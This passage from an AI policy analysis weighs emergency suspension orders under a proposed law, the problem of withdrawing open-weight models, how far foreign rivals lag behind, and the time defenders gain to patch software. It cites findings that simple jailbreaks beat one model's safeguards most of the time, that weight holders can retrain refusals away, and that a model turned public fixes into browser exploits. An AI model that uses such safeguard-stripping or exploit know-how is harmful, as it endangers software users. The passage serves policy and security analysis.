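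These rules would have given Anthropic written reasons, and probably time to block Amazon's technique before losing its customers. Hearings and courts offer much weaker protection. If the Secretary had served a provisional order on June 12, Anthropic would have had until June 22 to request a hearing. The Secretary would have had to show "adequate evidence" for the order and decide within 30 days of the request. The order would have lapsed by July 27 unless a final order had replaced it. A final order would have lasted another 90 days, until October 25 if issued on July 27.

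No court could review the provisional order until a final order was issued, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The real suspension ended on June 30, so an equally weak order under the Act could have lasted just as long and ended before any judge reviewed it. After a final order, the federal district court in Washington would have to set a schedule within ten days of a lawsuit, but the order would normally stay in force meanwhile. Allowing an immediate appeal solely on whether the Secretary had any technical evidence would fix most of this problem without much delay.

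The bill also makes these orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other action taken on that ground. But an administration could avoid the limit by giving a different reason. The June directive cited national security, and a future one could describe a risk as serious without calling it catastrophic or imminent.

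Another weakness is that the Secretary could make a final order without a technical assessment. The Secretary must prepare one beforehand using any relevant methods the Secretary has published, but this requirement would not apply if the Secretary had published no methods.

Emergency orders would also be poorly suited to most outdated certificates, because a new jailbreak will rarely make a catastrophe imminent. A law with a release gate would need a milder power. It might let the certifier suspend the affected feature for ten days while it re-tests the model. The suspension would then lapse unless the tests confirmed the problem. Sexton similarly wants decisions to be time-bound and as reversible as possible.

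### Models that nobody can withdraw

Anthropic could remove Fable 5 in less than five hours because it ran on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, the same directive would have stopped only the official service. Anyone who had downloaded a copy could have kept using it and passed it on.

Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would have the same limit. They would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them, but not a stranger who had downloaded the weights a month before the order.

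GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, shows the difficulty a certifier would face. Help Net Security reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) that the testing firm Irregular gave the model 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Irregular's result is consistent with theirs. Even much better safeguards would have been temporary, because people who have the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

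Certification has to be stricter for an open-weight model because the certifier can't correct its decision after release. The certifier should test the model with its refusals removed and after some retraining on attack exercises, and should leave a margin for better tools and cheaper computing. An expiry date would mean little, since users could ignore it. A certificate for a hosted service shouldn't cover publication of the same model's weights.

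A developer could offer the model as a service first and publish the weights some months later if nothing alarming had happened. This would give the certifier evidence from real use while the developer could still withdraw the model. It would also delay the benefits of open models. AISI notes that people can run them without sending their data to the developer, adapt them to their own needs, and rely on them not to change. Safety researchers also use open models.

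Governments might still slow the spread of published weights. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the weights of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup uses 64 or more specialized chips. Most people would have to rent that equipment, so a government could order cloud companies to stop hosting the model. This would inconvenience casual users, but it would not inconvenience a foreign state or a criminal group with a supplier abroad, and it would do little about smaller models.

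Theft creates the same problem without the benefits. If thieves copied the flaw-finding model's weights, suspending the hosted version would take the model away from defenders but not from the thieves. The better response would be to warn the makers of vulnerable software and give them more access to the model.

### Rivals outside the gate

An American gate can't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights abroad. If the certifier holds a model back for d months, and a rival outside the law needs g months to match it, attackers have to wait for only the smaller of the two:

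delay = min(d, g)

Estimates of g depend on the skill and the test. For cyberattacks, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months for the open models it tested, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

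The gap in general ability is shorter. In December the engineer Sebastian Raschka compared models on a fixed index. According to a Japanese news summary of his analysis, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's release. The gap grows daily until the next open model appears, and by December 3 it was 93 days. Most of the open models Raschka tracked came out two to six months behind.

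These figures probably make open models look somewhat better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones, which developers can more easily prepare for. The blogger Zvi adds in *On Kimi K3* that progress is faster than it used to be, so a shorter gap in time can still be a large gap in ability.

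Barry's estimate is the most relevant to the flaw-finding model. If the certifier refused to certify the model for a year, criminals could expect an open model of similar skill after six or seven months. From then on, the refusal would mainly keep customers from using a model with filters and monitoring, while a similar model without them was freely available. A refusal therefore needs an expiry date as much as a certificate does.

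The gap also limits how long a review can take before it hurts the developer. If Fable 5.1 had spent 60 days in review and its rival had kept to the same schedule, a 64-day lead would have shrunk to four days. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* argued in July that unpredictable American decisions about access were pushing users towards Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, use of Chinese models tripled between May and June, while use of American ones rose by two thirds. Low prices could explain much of this, so it is weak evidence about the suspension's effect.

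However, g depends partly on the gate. Rivals train partly on the outputs of released models, and Zvi thinks this was clearly part of how Kimi K3 was made. If the public can't query the flaw-finding model, competitors can't copy it that way and may need longer to catch up. Foreign developers also sometimes delay releases voluntarily. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights. An agreement between governments to lengthen such checks would extend the delay more than a stricter American gate could.

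### What the delay is worth to defenders

A well-staffed software company with access to the restricted model can fix many bugs in six months. In April, after getting access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla probably can't sustain that rate, since the easiest bugs get fixed first, but even one such month removes many vulnerabilities that a later open model could have found.

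A security fix protects people only once they install it, and until then, publishing it can show attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read files on the victim's computer and steal saved passwords. Fixing bugs faster therefore creates more of these openings unless companies also ship their updates faster.

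Let f be the time defenders need to find and fix a flaw, and s the time until users have installed the fix. The delay protects those users in full only if

f + s < delay

With a six-month delay, a browser maker that finds a flaw in one month and updates nearly all users in the next has four months to spare. A hospital scanner updated once a year may still be vulnerable when the open model is released. The delay mainly gives that hospital time to disconnect the scanner from the internet.
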